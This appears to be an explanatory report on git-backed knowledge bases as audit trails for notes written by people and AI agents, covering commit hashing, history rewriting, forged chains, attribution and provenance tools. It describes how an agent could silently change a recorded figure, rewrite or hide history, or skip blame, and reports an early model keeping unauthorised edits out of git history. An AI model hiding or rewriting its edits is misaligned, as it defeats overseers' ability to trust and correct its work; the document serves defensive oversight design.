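# Version-controlled knowledge bases as audit trails for human and agent co-authorship

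## Shared notes written by people and agents, and what git records about them

A knowledge base is a shared collection of notes for later use, such as test results, summaries of papers, design decisions and instructions for running a server. People used to write nearly all of these notes, but agents now write some of them. An agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as editing files, with little step-by-step direction. It may read a team's notes before a task and revise them afterwards. Teams often keep these notes as plain text files under git, the version-control system that most software projects use to store successive versions of their code. Git saves each version with an author's name, a time and a message. Whether this record can be used to oversee what agents do to shared notes depends on exactly what git stores and who supplies each part of it.

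### Wikis that a language model maintains

Much of the current practice goes back to *LLM Wiki*, a short text from April 2026 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy (2026) complains that language models usually search documents afresh for every question, answer from the passages they find, and keep nothing. He proposes having the model read each source once, write what it learns into a set of linked pages, and keep those pages current. The pages are in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links.

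The pattern has three layers. The first is the raw sources, which the model reads but never changes. The second is the wiki, which the model maintains: "You read it; the LLM writes it." The third is a file of instructions, which Karpathy calls the schema, on how the model should lay out pages and what steps it should follow. The wiki also holds an index and an append-only log, where the model records what it has done and when. Day to day, the model ingests new sources, answers questions from the pages (filing good answers as new pages), and periodically "lints" the wiki, checking for contradictions, stale claims and missing links.

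One new source may change 10 to 15 wiki pages, so a batch of fifty could produce 500 to 750 page edits for somebody to check. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and read the updates, but he also allows for batches with less supervision. He suggests team wikis that draw on chat threads, meeting transcripts and customer calls, "possibly with humans in the loop". He mentions version control only in one tip near the end, where he says the wiki is "just a git repo of markdown files" and so has version history built in.

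Others quickly took up the idea. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026), an economic analysis of such wikis, lists several open-source versions and calls them personal-grade prototypes.

 

Some installations are nonetheless large. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) studied a personal wiki of 709 pages. Jones (2026), in *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory*, describes an agent that keeps pages on the speakers, sessions and trends of several conferences. One commenter under Karpathy's text reports that scheduled scripts refresh about 7,500 notes on a fleet of servers, and that these notes serve as the operational source of truth.

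Another commenter there worried that when a model keeps rewriting its pages, nuance may be lost and invented facts may come to be accepted. A third responded by describing a check in which the model compares each new source with the pages it touches and marks serious contradictions. A small script then blocks the commit until a person has resolved them, but it can only act on contradictions the model has marked. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) goes further. Its business system uses wiki pages only as background reading, because compiling sources into pages loses information, and treats only claims with a source behind them as authoritative. This rule is sound, though it gives up some of the convenience that leads people to build these wikis.

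*WikiKB*, a tool from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, stores notes in the wiki that comes with every GitHub repository. People and agents can add local documents, web pages or GitHub issues, and the tool turns each into a Markdown page with tags and a note of its source. Adding and searching don't require a language model. GitHub Next lists "Reviewable" among the design principles, explaining that git history preserves changes. A team can review those changes, but the design doesn't require anyone to.

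Saboia Moreira and Sweet (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, built a template for wikis with several human and several agent writers. Every log entry gets its own commit and must open with a line naming the person and the agent they used. Writers may add to and amend pages but, by convention, never delete them. The checklist to complete before each commit includes checking whether real output backs the numbers. The template gives one coding agent, Claude Code, advance permission to commit changes to the wiki but not to push them to the shared copy.

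### What git stores

Git's documentation describes the system in terms of a few kinds of object. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the files in a directory, with the ID of each one's blob. A commit is one saved state of all the files, and it contains:

- the ID of the top-level tree, and through it the full contents of every file
- the ID of the commit before it, its parent (a merge of two lines of work has two parents or more)
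- an author and a time
- a committer and a time
- a message

Git saves the whole state at each commit without storing unchanged files again. If a commit changes two files out of a thousand, git makes two new blobs and reuses the IDs of the other 998.

Each ID is a hash, a fingerprint that git computes from the object's type and contents, so different contents give a different ID. Each commit includes its parent's ID, so the latest commit's ID depends on every commit before it. This chain of commits is the history. A branch is a name that points to one commit and moves forward with each new one, so a person and an agent can work on separate branches and merge the results later.

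A commit's author and committer are often, but not always, the same. The handbook *Pro Git*, quoted in the mailing-list thread *The difference between author and committer*, defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. Neither field has a place to record that an agent wrote the work at somebody's request.

A diff shows what a commit changed by comparing two versions of a text. Git computes diffs on demand from the saved states instead of storing them. Another tool, git blame, labels each line of a file with the commit and author that last modified it. According to Git's manual page for blame, the report omits deleted or replaced lines. To find those, a reader needs a diff or a "pickaxe" search, which looks through the history for a particular string.

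Git history records only committed states. If an agent reads eleven pages, changes a figure, changes it back and commits once at the end, the history contains that one commit but no trace of the pages the agent read or the change it reversed.

### What an audit trail must answer

An audit trail is a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who changed what, when and why, and can tell whether the record is complete. Drug makers have worked with a similar notion for decades because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects their records. The FDA's draft guidance on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), *Data Integrity and Compliance With CGMP* (2016), called the trail a chronology of the "who, what, when, and why" of a record. The final version, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), drops that phrase but still describes a record that lets someone reconstruct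 the course of events. It also tells firms to ask whether their controls ensure complete data.

Git has a place for each of these answers. They do not all deserve the same trust.

| Question | What git keeps | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Two saved states to compare | Git computes it from the files |
| Who changed it? | Author and committer fields | Settings that the user or agent can choose |
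| When? | Two times | The computer's clock, unless the user sets another time |
| Why? | The commit message | Whatever the person or agent writes |
| Is anything missing? | Links from each commit to its parent | Git can check the links, but not whether this is the chain that others saw earlier |

Git determines mechanically what changed, regardless of how the agent describes its edit. The reason recorded for a change is the agent's or person's own account. The log file in Karpathy's pattern is also such an account, and the agent could edit it because it is an ordinary text file. *Lore* (2026) proposes a fixed structure for commit messages so that later readers can find the reasons behind a decision, but this structure does not ensure that the reasons are true.

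The legal rule behind the FDA's guidance is a useful comparison, although it binds only companies whose records fall under the agency's regulations. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* (section 11.10 of title 21 of the US federal regulations) requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when operators create, modify or delete electronic records. Changes to a record "shall not obscure previously recorded information." Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the records and make it available to inspectors.

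Git is good at keeping changes from obscuring earlier records. When an agent overwrites a paragraph, the old one stays word for word in the earlier commit. Git is worse at recording changes independently, because the person or agent who makes a commit can also choose the author name and time it shows. Retention depends on how git is used, since it may delete commits that no branch, tag or local log still leads to. The FDA's rule on electronic records also requires limits on who may alter records, and written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures. A team has to add both outside git. The FDA also counts attempts to access a system as part of an audit trail, but git doesn't record reads or failed access attempts.

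Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, an opinion piece for the pharmaceutical industry, argues that a log to which software only adds entries proves little, because a database administrator can still alter a row by hand without anyone knowing. Buta recommends linking the rows by hashes but grants that the rule does not require it. Git links commits this way by design. These links show that a history is internally consistent, but not whether someone has replaced the whole history with another.

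### Who made the edit, and what supports the claim

*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), on databases of linked facts, says that "provenance" commonly covers both who asserted a statement and which source it derives from. For shared notes, it is useful to separate the two. Git supplies edit provenance, which is information about who or what made a change, and how. Claim provenance, which is information about the source a statement rests on, has to be in the notes themselves, as a link to a lab sheet or a paper. WikiKB attaches claim provenance to a page when it takes in a document.

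A false claim can have good edit provenance. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a design for agents with lasting memory, treats checking who wrote an entry and checking whether its claim is supported as separate tasks. A valid cryptographic signature shows that a named party wrote an entry, but not that the party was honest or accurate. An entry can also be in the current version without being true. For claim provenance, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that researchers separately assess whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the writer left evidence out. For example, a note may link to the right lab sheet but give a number that the sheet contradicts.

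An investigator needs both edit provenance, to find when the change was made and who can explain it, and claim provenance, to find the evidence that settles which version is right.

### Git as a memory for agents

Another argument for git is that agents work better when they can consult a versioned memory. *Git Context Controller* (2025) gave agents commands modelled on git's commit and branch for organising their working notes and, according to *Lore*, reported state-of-the-art results on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. That design helps an agent within one task. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether a memory of past problems helps with new ones.

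Their system turns an agent's reasoning into a git repository. Each scored step becomes a commit, and the agent looks things up by searching its own history. To test whether the store matters, they compared five options: no memory, a Markdown file, a vector database (which finds texts of similar meaning), a graph of linked concepts, and git. The main tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). Most runs used open models with 7 or 9 billion parameters, and a follow-up used one with 32 billion.

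Git memory did not reliably improve the agent's accuracy, and neither did any other store. In an early test on 40 science questions, the agent scored 72.5% with git memory and 57.5% without memory. The 95% confidence interval for that 15-point gain ran from −2.5 to +32.5, so the comparison was repeated on 98 questions before it was reported, and the gain shrank to 1.0 point. In the largest test, 500 mathematics problems, the agent scored 0.8 points lower with git memory than without memory, with an interval from −4.2 to +2.4. Sampling five answers and taking the most common one did reliably improve accuracy, by 3.4 points.

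Memory improved scores only when the stored example was nearly identical to the new problem. In those cases, the smaller model gained 12 to 13.5 points and the larger one gained 22.5 to 28.5. An example with the same method but different numbers helped neither model, which suggests that the models were retrieving answers rather than learning methods.

The authors therefore base their case for git on auditability, history and merging, and their tests detected no loss of accuracy from using it. They say this result does not cover frontier models. Writing an entry takes only about 15 milliseconds, and reading one takes about 48. To demonstrate auditability, the authors searched their own commits for leaked test answers and found none. That is a real use of a history, but the people searching had built the system and knew which string to look for. The paper contains no trial in which a reviewer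 has to find a bad edit in a history.

In an experiment closer to the case of shared notes, Shekar and colleagues planted five contradictory lessons on separate branches. Git reported all five as merge conflicts, while joining the files kept every contradiction without a warning. Git caught the contradictions only when each topic had its own file. When file names depended on the content, contradictory lessons ended up in separate files and went unnoticed. Git also reports a conflict only when changes from two branches clash, so an agent that edits a page in successive commits on a single branch triggers none.

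### A number that changes in a tidy-up

Suppose a team keeps a page on a series of tests, and one line reads "4 of 20 samples failed". An agent tidies the page. It turns paragraphs into lists, evens out the headings, and saves the result as a commit of 180 lines titled "improve formatting". Somewhere in the diff stand these two lines:

```
-4 of 20 samples failed.
+* 2 of 20 samples failed.
```

This is a silent rewrite, a change to the meaning of an existing record that nobody requested or announced. The failure rate on the page is now 10% instead of 20%. Any link from that line to the lab sheet is still there, but the sheet no longer supports the line.

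Git has kept enough to prove what happened. The earlier commit contains the old count, and searching the history for "4 of 20" would find the commit that removed it, but a reader would need to suspect that phrase already. Running git blame on the new line shows the formatting commit, whose title gives no reason to look further. If the agent worked under a colleague's git settings, the author field shows the colleague.

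A falling number is not suspicious in itself, either. In one project that Saboia Moreira and Sweet describe, two experiments were each reported to have answered 20 of 20 questions. A later audit found evidence for only 14 answers in one and 12 in the other, and after a fix both counts rose to 18. The reductions were honest corrections, but in a diff they would look much like the agent's error, because both replace a count with a lower one. To tell them apart, a person has to check the stated reason for the change against a source, so the record needs to include both.

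So the version history supports oversight of the agent only if all four conditions hold, and each can fail separately.

1. The history is intact. The commit with "4 of 20" still exists, in the same chain that the team saw last week.
2. Each edit carries a reliable mark of who or what made it. The team can tell that an agent changed the line, which agent it was, and who set it to work.
3. A reader or a program can notice the changed meaning. One digit has to stand out from 180 lines of harmless reformatting.
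4. Somebody looks in time and can act. That means before the team plans its next batch around a 10% failure rate, and with the means to restore the count.

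## Whether the history itself can be trusted

The commit that contains "4 of 20 samples failed" can settle an argument about the failure rate only if it is still in the history, unaltered. The links between commits make it hard to alter a single commit unnoticed. But Git also makes it easy to replace a series of commits with new ones that form an equally consistent chain.

### How the hashes link the commits

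Git works out IDs from the bottom up: first each file's, then each folder's, then the commit's. Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, notes that a commit's hash also covers its signature, if it has one. For an unsigned commit with one parent, the calculation is:

ID(n) = H( tree(n), ID(n − 1), names, times and message )

Here H is the hash function, n counts the commits and tree(n) is the ID of the top-level folder. thoughtram's *the anatomy of a git commit* (2014) traces the effect of adding one space to a style sheet. The space changes the hash of the style sheet, then the hashes of its folder and the top-level folder. This changes the commit's ID and the ID of every later commit. Anyone can repeat the calculation. GitLab (2023) unpacked a stored commit, ran an ordinary SHA-1 program on it and got the commit's ID back.

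This table lists five commits to an example page of test results. The commit IDs are invented and shortened to four characters (real ones have 40).

| Commit | What it did | Original ID | ID after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Created the page | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| 2 | Added "4 of 20 samples failed" | 8c20 | e771 |
| 3 | Added a link to the lab sheet | 51d9 | 0b4e |
| 4 | Corrected a date | a6f3 | 97c2 |
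| 5 | Added a summary | d40b | 2ea8 |

A forger wants the second commit to appear to have always said "2 of 20". Changing the line gives the file a new hash, which changes the second commit's ID from 8c20 to e771. The third commit includes its parent's ID, so its own ID changes to 0b4e, and the IDs of the fourth and fifth change in the same way. Each commit holds the full state of the files, so the old count also appears in commits 3 to 5. The forger has to change it there too, or the diff between the second and third commits would show a 2 turning into a 4.

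Git's integrity check, `git fsck`, finds nothing wrong with the new chain, since every ID matches its content and every parent exists. A reader who receives only this chain has nothing to compare it with. But a colleague who wrote down d40b last week can use Git to check whether that commit is an ancestor of the current version, and will find that it isn't. Any of the original second to fifth IDs would expose the change, but the first would not, because both chains begin with it. A saved ID therefore lets someone detect changes to the history up to and including that commit, but not to later commits.

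The colleague needs the full ID. Git often displays only the first seven characters, which allow 16⁷ combinations, or about 268 million. By adjusting the time or adding spaces to the message, a forger with an ordinary computer can quickly produce an altered commit whose ID starts with the same seven characters. Even with the full ID, the colleague can prove only that the chain has changed, and needs a copy of the old commit to see what the page used to say.

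The same content can also appear under two IDs. Ginesin showed that someone without the signing key can re-encode the signature on a signed commit. This produces a second commit with the same files, names and message but a different ID, and GitHub marks both as "Verified". A team that blocks a bad commit only by its ID could therefore let it back in under another. The method is of little use for rewriting notes, because a reader who asks for the original full ID still gets the original commit, and re-encoding an older commit invalidates the signatures on all the signed commits after it.

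### Commands that replace history

The forger in the example needs no special tools. Git comes with commands that replace commits, and programmers use them every day to tidy their work before sharing it:

- Amending replaces the latest commit with a corrected one.
- Rebasing replays a series of commits on top of a different parent, and lets the user edit, reorder or leave out commits on the way.
- Squashing combines several commits into one, so the states in between disappear from the branch.
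- Force-pushing makes a shared server accept the replacement. Git normally rejects a push that would drop commits from the server's branch.

These commands write new commits and move the branch name to the last of them, leaving the old commits unchanged. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022), about a system for distributing software, calls Git "append-only". That is a fair description of the stored commits but not of the branch names, which readers usually use to find the current version.

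Git's developers made commit history easier to rewrite during 2026. In April, GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.54.0?* (2026) announced `git history`, a command for editing that history. The June release added a way to fold new changes into an existing commit (GitLab, *What's new in Git 2.55.0?*, 2026), and the September release added a `drop` command (Nayak, *What's new in Git 2.56.0?*, 2026). Nesbitt's *This Week in Source Control* (2026) reports that a preview of version 2.98 can squash a range of commits and replay the later ones on top. If the user has turned on signing, `git history` now signs the commits it rewrites, so a replaced chain can carry new, valid signatures.

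Git keeps a local record of what the branch names used to point to, called the reference log or reflog. After a rebase, the old chain no longer belongs to any branch, but the reflog still lists its last commit, and a user can restore the chain from there. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days if their commits are still part of the branch, but for only 30 days if they are not, after which its routine clean-up may permanently delete the old commits. Pushes and clones don't include the reflog, and a repository on a shared server has none unless somebody turns it on. Anyone who can run commands in a working copy, including many agents, can also empty its reflog immediately.

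When someone replaces a branch's history on the server, the only warning to a colleague who already has a copy is the "forced update" that Git prints beside the branch name at the next fetch. The colleague may overlook it, and an agent that starts each task from a fresh clone never receives it, because a fresh clone has no earlier position to compare. Git can detect that two histories differ if it has both, or one of them and a commit ID from the other, but it does not prevent the replacement and cannot tell which history is the right one.

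A history can also mislead readers when nobody has rewritten it. The command `git replace` makes Git display one stored object wherever a user asks for another, under the old ID. Such replacements stay in one copy unless someone deliberately shares them, and Git has an option to ignore them. The 2.98 preview adds a less conspicuous way to mislead. According to Nesbitt, `git blame` will by default skip the commits listed in a file called `.git-blame-ignore-revs`, if the working folder contains one. Projects use these lists to skip bulk reformatting, so that blame shows who last changed a line's substance. But whoever can edit the notes can usually edit the list too. If an agent alters a line in a commit labelled "improve formatting" and adds that commit to the list, blame will probably show the line's previous author instead.

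### What never enters the history

According to Git's handbook, a commit takes its content from the staging area, where the user or agent has marked changes for inclusion. Edits that are never committed are therefore missing from the history, which matters most when several agents read the same folder on one disk. Suppose one agent changes a count on a page to 2 of 20, a second agent reads the page and plans the next batch of tests, and the first agent then restores the count before committing. The history is intact, but it doesn't include the count on which the second agent based its plan.

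Git also leaves out any new file that matches a pattern in `.gitignore`, which teams use for passwords and temporary files. If agents keep instructions or working notes in an ignored file, their behaviour may change without any commit to explain it. The record of an agent's individual steps can also disappear when its work is merged, because many teams squash a branch into one commit and then delete the branch.

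Note-keeping products with a version history of their own have to decide what counts as a version. Hjarni, a service that people can connect to assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, documents its choices unusually clearly. Hjarni's *Note history and Trash* promises an immutable version for every content edit, then gives the exceptions:

- A change to a note's summary alone creates no version.
- Archiving a folder changes all its notes but produces a single entry for the folder.
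- Successive edits by one author become one version if each comes within 2 minutes of the last, for up to 10 minutes.
- Permanently deleting a note removes its history. This happens automatically after 30 days in the trash, or sooner if a user chooses it.

These choices are reasonable for a product whose history people have to read. Hjarni's example is an assistant that ticks eight checkboxes in a burst, which would otherwise add eight entries to the list. But the resulting history is incomplete as an audit trail. An agent that uses summaries to decide which notes to open could act on a summary that no version preserves. The count that changed briefly and changed back would also go unrecorded here if the same agent made both edits within two minutes.

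An agent may also deliberately leave its edits unrecorded. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) reports that an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview kept unauthorised edits out of the git history. Hashes cannot reveal such an omission because they cover only committed content.

### SHA-1 collisions and the move to SHA-256

All of this depends on different contents having different hashes. The Linux news site LWN points out that a repository's integrity is no stronger than its hash function, which in Git has been SHA-1 since 2005. Accidental matches are not a concern. Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, estimates that a project would need about 1.4 septillion random files, or roughly 2⁸⁰, before two shared a hash by chance.

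Deliberate collisions take much less computation. Git's list of planned breaking changes cites SHAttered, a 2017 attack that produced two valid PDF files with the same hash in 2⁶³ operations, about 131,000 times fewer than 2⁸⁰. A 2020 attack called Shambles takes about as many operations and lets the attacker choose how each of the two files begins. Chacon puts the cost today at a few tens of thousands of dollars.

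In a collision attack, the attacker creates two files with the same hash, gets people to accept the harmless one and later swaps in the other. Matching the hash of a file somebody else has already written, known as a second-preimage attack, is far harder, and nobody has managed it for SHA-1. An agent therefore couldn't use a collision to change a colleague's existing "4 of 20". It would have to write the original page itself and include a block of seemingly random data to make the hashes match, which would look strange in a plain-text note. Git also has protections against the known attacks.

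A forger who can easily rewrite history with a rebase has little reason to compute a hash collision. A collision would help only against a colleague who kept the old commit ID, since both the original and forged files would match it. Chacon concludes that changing Git's default hash will cause enormous expense for almost no practical value. The Git project considers it only a matter of time before SHA-1 is broken completely. Chacon's point about cost is persuasive for a shared page that changes every week, but a team that expects its notes to serve as evidence in ten years has good reason to want the stronger hash function.

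Git 3.0 will use SHA-256 by default for new repositories. The project has no plan to drop SHA-1, so existing repositories can keep using it. On 2 December 2026 Nesbitt listed the first preview of Git 2.98, the third-to-last release before 3.0 according to its release notes. A team can already choose SHA-256 when it creates a repository, but other software may not accept that repository. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon* noted in September 2026 that GitHub still did not support SHA-256 repositories. In autumn 2025, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *When should we release Git 3.0?* estimated that making the two formats work together would take 200 to 400 patches, about 100 of which existed. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, according to GitLab's *Support for SHA256 repositories*.

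Converting a repository gives every commit a new ID. A team that stored the old IDs elsewhere as a safeguard then needs a reliable table matching them to the new ones.

### Evidence outside the writer's control

The simplest protection against rewriting is a protected branch. The hosting service blocks forced pushes to the branch and prevents its deletion, so writers can only add commits. Teams that run their own server can get the same effect with a Git setting. This works as long as anyone who wants to rewrite the history can't switch the rule off. Administrators usually can, and so can an agent using an administrator's login.

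In the issue of 11 November, Nesbitt describes a storage system that GitHub is testing. It records each movement of a branch in a log kept on several machines. An update takes effect only if the branch still points to the commit the writer expected and enough of the machines confirm the change. In internal tests, one repository accepted 7,200 pushes per second from 5,000 agents working at once, so a host could keep such a log even for a very busy knowledge base. The system is still in a limited private preview, and a team that relied on its log would still have to trust GitHub.

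Another party can instead keep a copy. This works only if the agent can't write to the copy, the two parties don't collude and somebody compares the versions. Git's standard mirror setting accepts forced updates, so the mirror's branch switches to the forged history at the next fetch, and clean-up may later delete the original commits there. To preserve them, the copy has to refuse forced updates or save each old branch position under a separate name. Even then, it can't protect history that was changed before it was fetched.

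Storing only the latest ID takes less space, and with a purpose-built log, the operator can prove much more from such a short record. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design for logs whose operator might be dishonest. It uses a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single root hash remains. With eight entries, the operator can prove that the third is present by supplying three hashes: those of the fourth entry, the first pair and the second half. The reader combines them with the third entry and checks that the result matches the root. The number of hashes needed grows only with the logarithm of the log's size. For a log of 80 million entries, the proofs took 3 kilobytes or less, while a simple chain of hashes might need 800 megabytes.

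A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a reader saved the root hash when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The saved root is also the hash of the first half of the current tree. The operator supplies the hash of the second half, and the reader hashes the two together. If the result matches the current root, the first four entries are unchanged. Git gives the same assurance to someone who saved an old commit ID, but the reader has to follow every commit in between. With a few thousand commits that takes a moment, so small teams gain little from the hash tree.

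Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, applies these proofs to the certificates that identify websites. Public logs record the certificates, and site owners can watch for any they didn't request. (Sigstore's public log does a similar job for software signatures.) The proofs alone can't detect a certificate that was never logged, but major browsers make such a certificate useless by rejecting any that comes without evidence of logging. People and agents who share notes could similarly disregard any version that isn't in the log. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different readers, so readers also have to compare roots.

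Whoever controls a Git server can also mislead readers when every commit is genuine. *On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions* (Torres-Arias et al., 2016) shows that they can hide recent work by pointing a branch at an older commit. Suppose a sixth commit corrects the count to 5 of 20 after a retest, but the server keeps presenting the fifth as the latest. All the hashes and signatures are valid, and the colleague who kept the fifth commit's ID finds that commit where it should be. Only someone who has seen the sixth can tell that anything is missing.

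One safeguard against tampering is a signed log of branch positions. Each push adds an entry with the branch name, the new commit's ID and a link to the previous entry, and readers check that the branch matches the latest entry. The tool gittuf keeps such a log in the repository, along with a policy on whose keys may change which branches and files. Anyone with a copy can then check the history without relying on the host. This works only if the agent has no key that can approve a rewrite and readers actually run the check. A server can still deceive a reader who has no other source by withholding both the newest commit and its log entry.

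GNU Guix's update program does some of this checking automatically. It verifies that authorised developers made all the commits it fetches, and by default it refuses to move to a version that doesn't descend from the installed one. Each user's machine therefore keeps the installed version's commit ID and checks new versions against it.

All these remedies fail if whoever writes the notes also administers their log. An agent's login should therefore let it add commits but not force-push, change the branch rules, write to the backup or use the keys that sign the log. Saboia Moreira and Sweet's template partly does this by letting the agent commit but not push. But the agent can still amend and rebase its local commits until somebody pushes them, so the history is dependable evidence only from the push onwards.

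A small team can set up this separation with little work. A scheduled job, running under an account that the agent can't use, fetches the main branch every hour, refuses forced updates and emails the latest commit's full ID to a colleague. The agent could still rewrite commits made since the last fetch without detection, but not older ones.

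## Recording who made an edit and why

Even if the team has secured its history and knows which commit changed "4 of 20" to "2 of 20", it still has to find out who can explain the change. Git shows one author for that commit, but at least five parties may have contributed to it.

### The parties behind one name

| Party | In the example | Why the team needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The colleague who typed "tidy this page" | To learn what the agent was supposed to do |
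| Account | The login that pushed the commit | To limit or block further edits |
| Agent program | The software that ran the model and edited the file | To find its logs and settings |
| Model | The language model that chose the words | To look for similar errors in its other edits |
| Approver | Whoever accepted the change, if anybody did | To learn whether a person read it |

Git's two name fields, author and committer, can't hold all five. If the agent commits with a colleague's settings, both fields usually show the colleague, as if that person had made the change themselves.

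### Author names and signatures

The author field is free text. Users enter a name and an email address in Git's settings, and Git copies them into each commit unless the user overrides them with an option. Git does not verify the name or the address. Hosting services often match the email address to an account and show that account's name and picture beside the commit, which makes the entry look more official than it is.

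In March 2021 someone exploited this to tamper with the source code of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The first commit, titled "Fix typo", bore the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and added a back door that would have let visitors run their own commands on a web server. Developers found it within hours and removed it, but a second commit, under the name of the maintainer Nikita Popov, put it back. Neither man had made the commits. Popov later told PHP's mailing list that the attacker had probably logged in with a password, perhaps from a leaked user database. Git would have accepted either name from anyone able to push.

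A signature is harder to fake. The signer's private key produces a code that covers the whole commit, including the author field, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key signed this exact commit. If a colleague's key lies unlocked on the computer where an agent works, Git can sign the agent's commits with it, and GitHub will mark them "Verified". In that case signing makes a wrong attribution more convincing. Nor does a signature establish who composed the text, since a colleague can paste in an agent's paragraph and sign it unread. (Attestations, signed statements about how somebody produced a file, can cover more.)

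Signatures are more informative when each agent has a key of its own that people don't use.

### Accounts and trailers

The simplest way to attribute an agent's edits is to give each agent its own account, as Wikipedia has long expected for bots. The hosting service can then use the login to identify which account pushed a commit, without relying on what the agent reports. The team can also restrict or close that account without affecting a colleague's access. But the login is recorded in the hosting service's logs, not in the commit, so a team that moves to another host may lose it. The account name also doesn't identify who requested the edit or which model made it, since the model behind an account can change.

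A trailer, such as `Co-authored-by` or `Assisted-by`, can supply what the account leaves out. It is part of the commit message, so nobody can change it later without changing the commit's ID. But whoever writes the message can omit the trailer or make it up. A trailer also covers the whole commit. If a colleague rewrote half of those 180 lines and the agent rewrote the other half, a reader can't tell from the trailer whose half contains the wrong count.

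### Line-level records

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the company that makes the Cursor code editor, addresses that problem by labelling ranges of lines. Its authors wrote it for software, but the format works for any text file. A record for the altered line could contain:

| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID and time | A unique number, and when the tool made the record | Yes |
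| File | `results.md` | Yes |
| Line range | 41 to 41 | Yes |
| Contributor | Human, AI, mixed or unknown | No |
| Model | Provider and model name | No |
| Conversation | A link to the session that produced the line | No |
| Revision | The commit to which the line numbers refer | No |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the lines, for finding them if they move | No |

To find out where line 41 came from, a reader runs `git blame` to get the commit that last touched it, opens the record for that commit, and looks for the range that includes the line.

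Most of what an investigator would want to know is in optional fields. A tool can comply with the format without stating whether a person or a model wrote the lines. It can also leave out the revision, and then the line numbers can't be matched to a particular version of the file. The format has no fields for who requested or approved the edit. The label "mixed" covers both a person's text that a model edited and a model's text that a person edited. An agent that corrupts a colleague's number and a colleague who corrects an agent's number would therefore both produce a "mixed" line, although these are opposite situations for the failure count. A range also has to point to lines that exist, so if an agent deletes a caveat, no line remains to carry the label.

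The draft's sample records fail its own schema because their version numbers have three parts and the schema expects two. Cursor lets each tool decide where to store the records and how to carry them through a rebase.

Git AI, a tool that is now part of OpenAI, stores its records in git notes, which are text attached to a commit but stored outside it. Its notes are kept under `refs/notes/ai`. The tool collects reports from agent programs as they edit files and works out at each commit which lines came from which session. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, it can now link a line to the exact tool call that produced it. These records are a better basis for a label than a trailer, which the agent may omit.

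Git stores notes outside the commit, so adding one doesn't change the commit's ID. The tool can therefore write its record after the commit exists, but the chain of hashes doesn't protect the label. Someone with permission to update the notes could change "AI" to "human" without changing any commit ID on the main branch. Notes have their own history, however, so a team can protect them with the same measures as the main branch, including a copy the agent can't reach. Git also omits notes from ordinary pushes and clones, so a colleague who clones the repository may not get the labels.

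### How labels disappear

If an agent and a colleague both commit to a branch and the team squashes their commits before merging, the resulting commit has one author field and one message, and whoever writes the message decides which trailers to keep. If the team rebases the branch instead, the author fields and messages normally survive, but the commits get new IDs, and any notes stay with the old commits unless a tool copies them. Cursor's format can avoid this problem in Jujutsu, a version-control system that, unlike Git, gives each change an ID that stays the same through a rebase.

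Git AI's developers have run into many of these failures. Squash merges, rebases and changes from forks (separate copies of a repository) dropped labels or put them on the wrong commits. In repositories with around 1,000 commits an hour, some uploads of notes failed because too many users were updating them at once. Changes to coding tools also caused labels to go missing, even when nobody rewrote history. GitHub's Copilot switched to different names for its tools, Cursor added a new editing tool, and OpenAI's Codex began sending names in a new form. In each case, Git AI stopped recognising the edits and recorded nothing, without a warning. The developers have since rewritten the code that carries labels through rebases and squashes, and test it with random sequences of these operations.

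One bug they fixed had credited people with the lines between an agent's edits. Assuming human authorship by default is dangerous for oversight, so a missing label should count as "unknown", a value that Cursor's format provides.

Ordinary editing also obscures who wrote what. If a second colleague adds a reference a week after the tidy-up, so that the line reads "2 of 20 samples failed (see sheet 7)", `git blame` attributes the whole line to that colleague, even though their commit didn't change the count. This happens more often in notes than in code because many people write each Markdown paragraph as a single long line, so adding one comma reassigns the whole paragraph.

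WikiWho, an algorithm that Fabian Flöck and Maribel Acosta published in 2014 for Wikipedia articles, traces the origin of each word and punctuation mark (tokens). It splits each version of a page into paragraphs, sentences and tokens. Paragraphs and sentences that match any earlier version keep their known origins, and the algorithm compares only the remaining text token by token. In the example, it would trace "of 20 samples failed" to the original author, "2" to the formatting commit, and the reference to the second colleague. If someone deletes a passage and another person restores it, WikiWho still credits the first writer, whereas `git blame` would credit the restorer. Flöck and Acosta tested it on 240 tokens whose origins people had established by hand, and it got 95% right.

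WikiWho is the right tool for tracing a changed number. It helps less when an agent rephrases a whole paragraph, because most of the tokens are then new even if the claims haven't changed. It also identifies the version that introduced the text, not the person who wrote it. If the formatting commit bears the name of a colleague who didn't make the edit, WikiWho will find the correct commit but name the wrong author.

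### Unlabelled commits in a project written by agents

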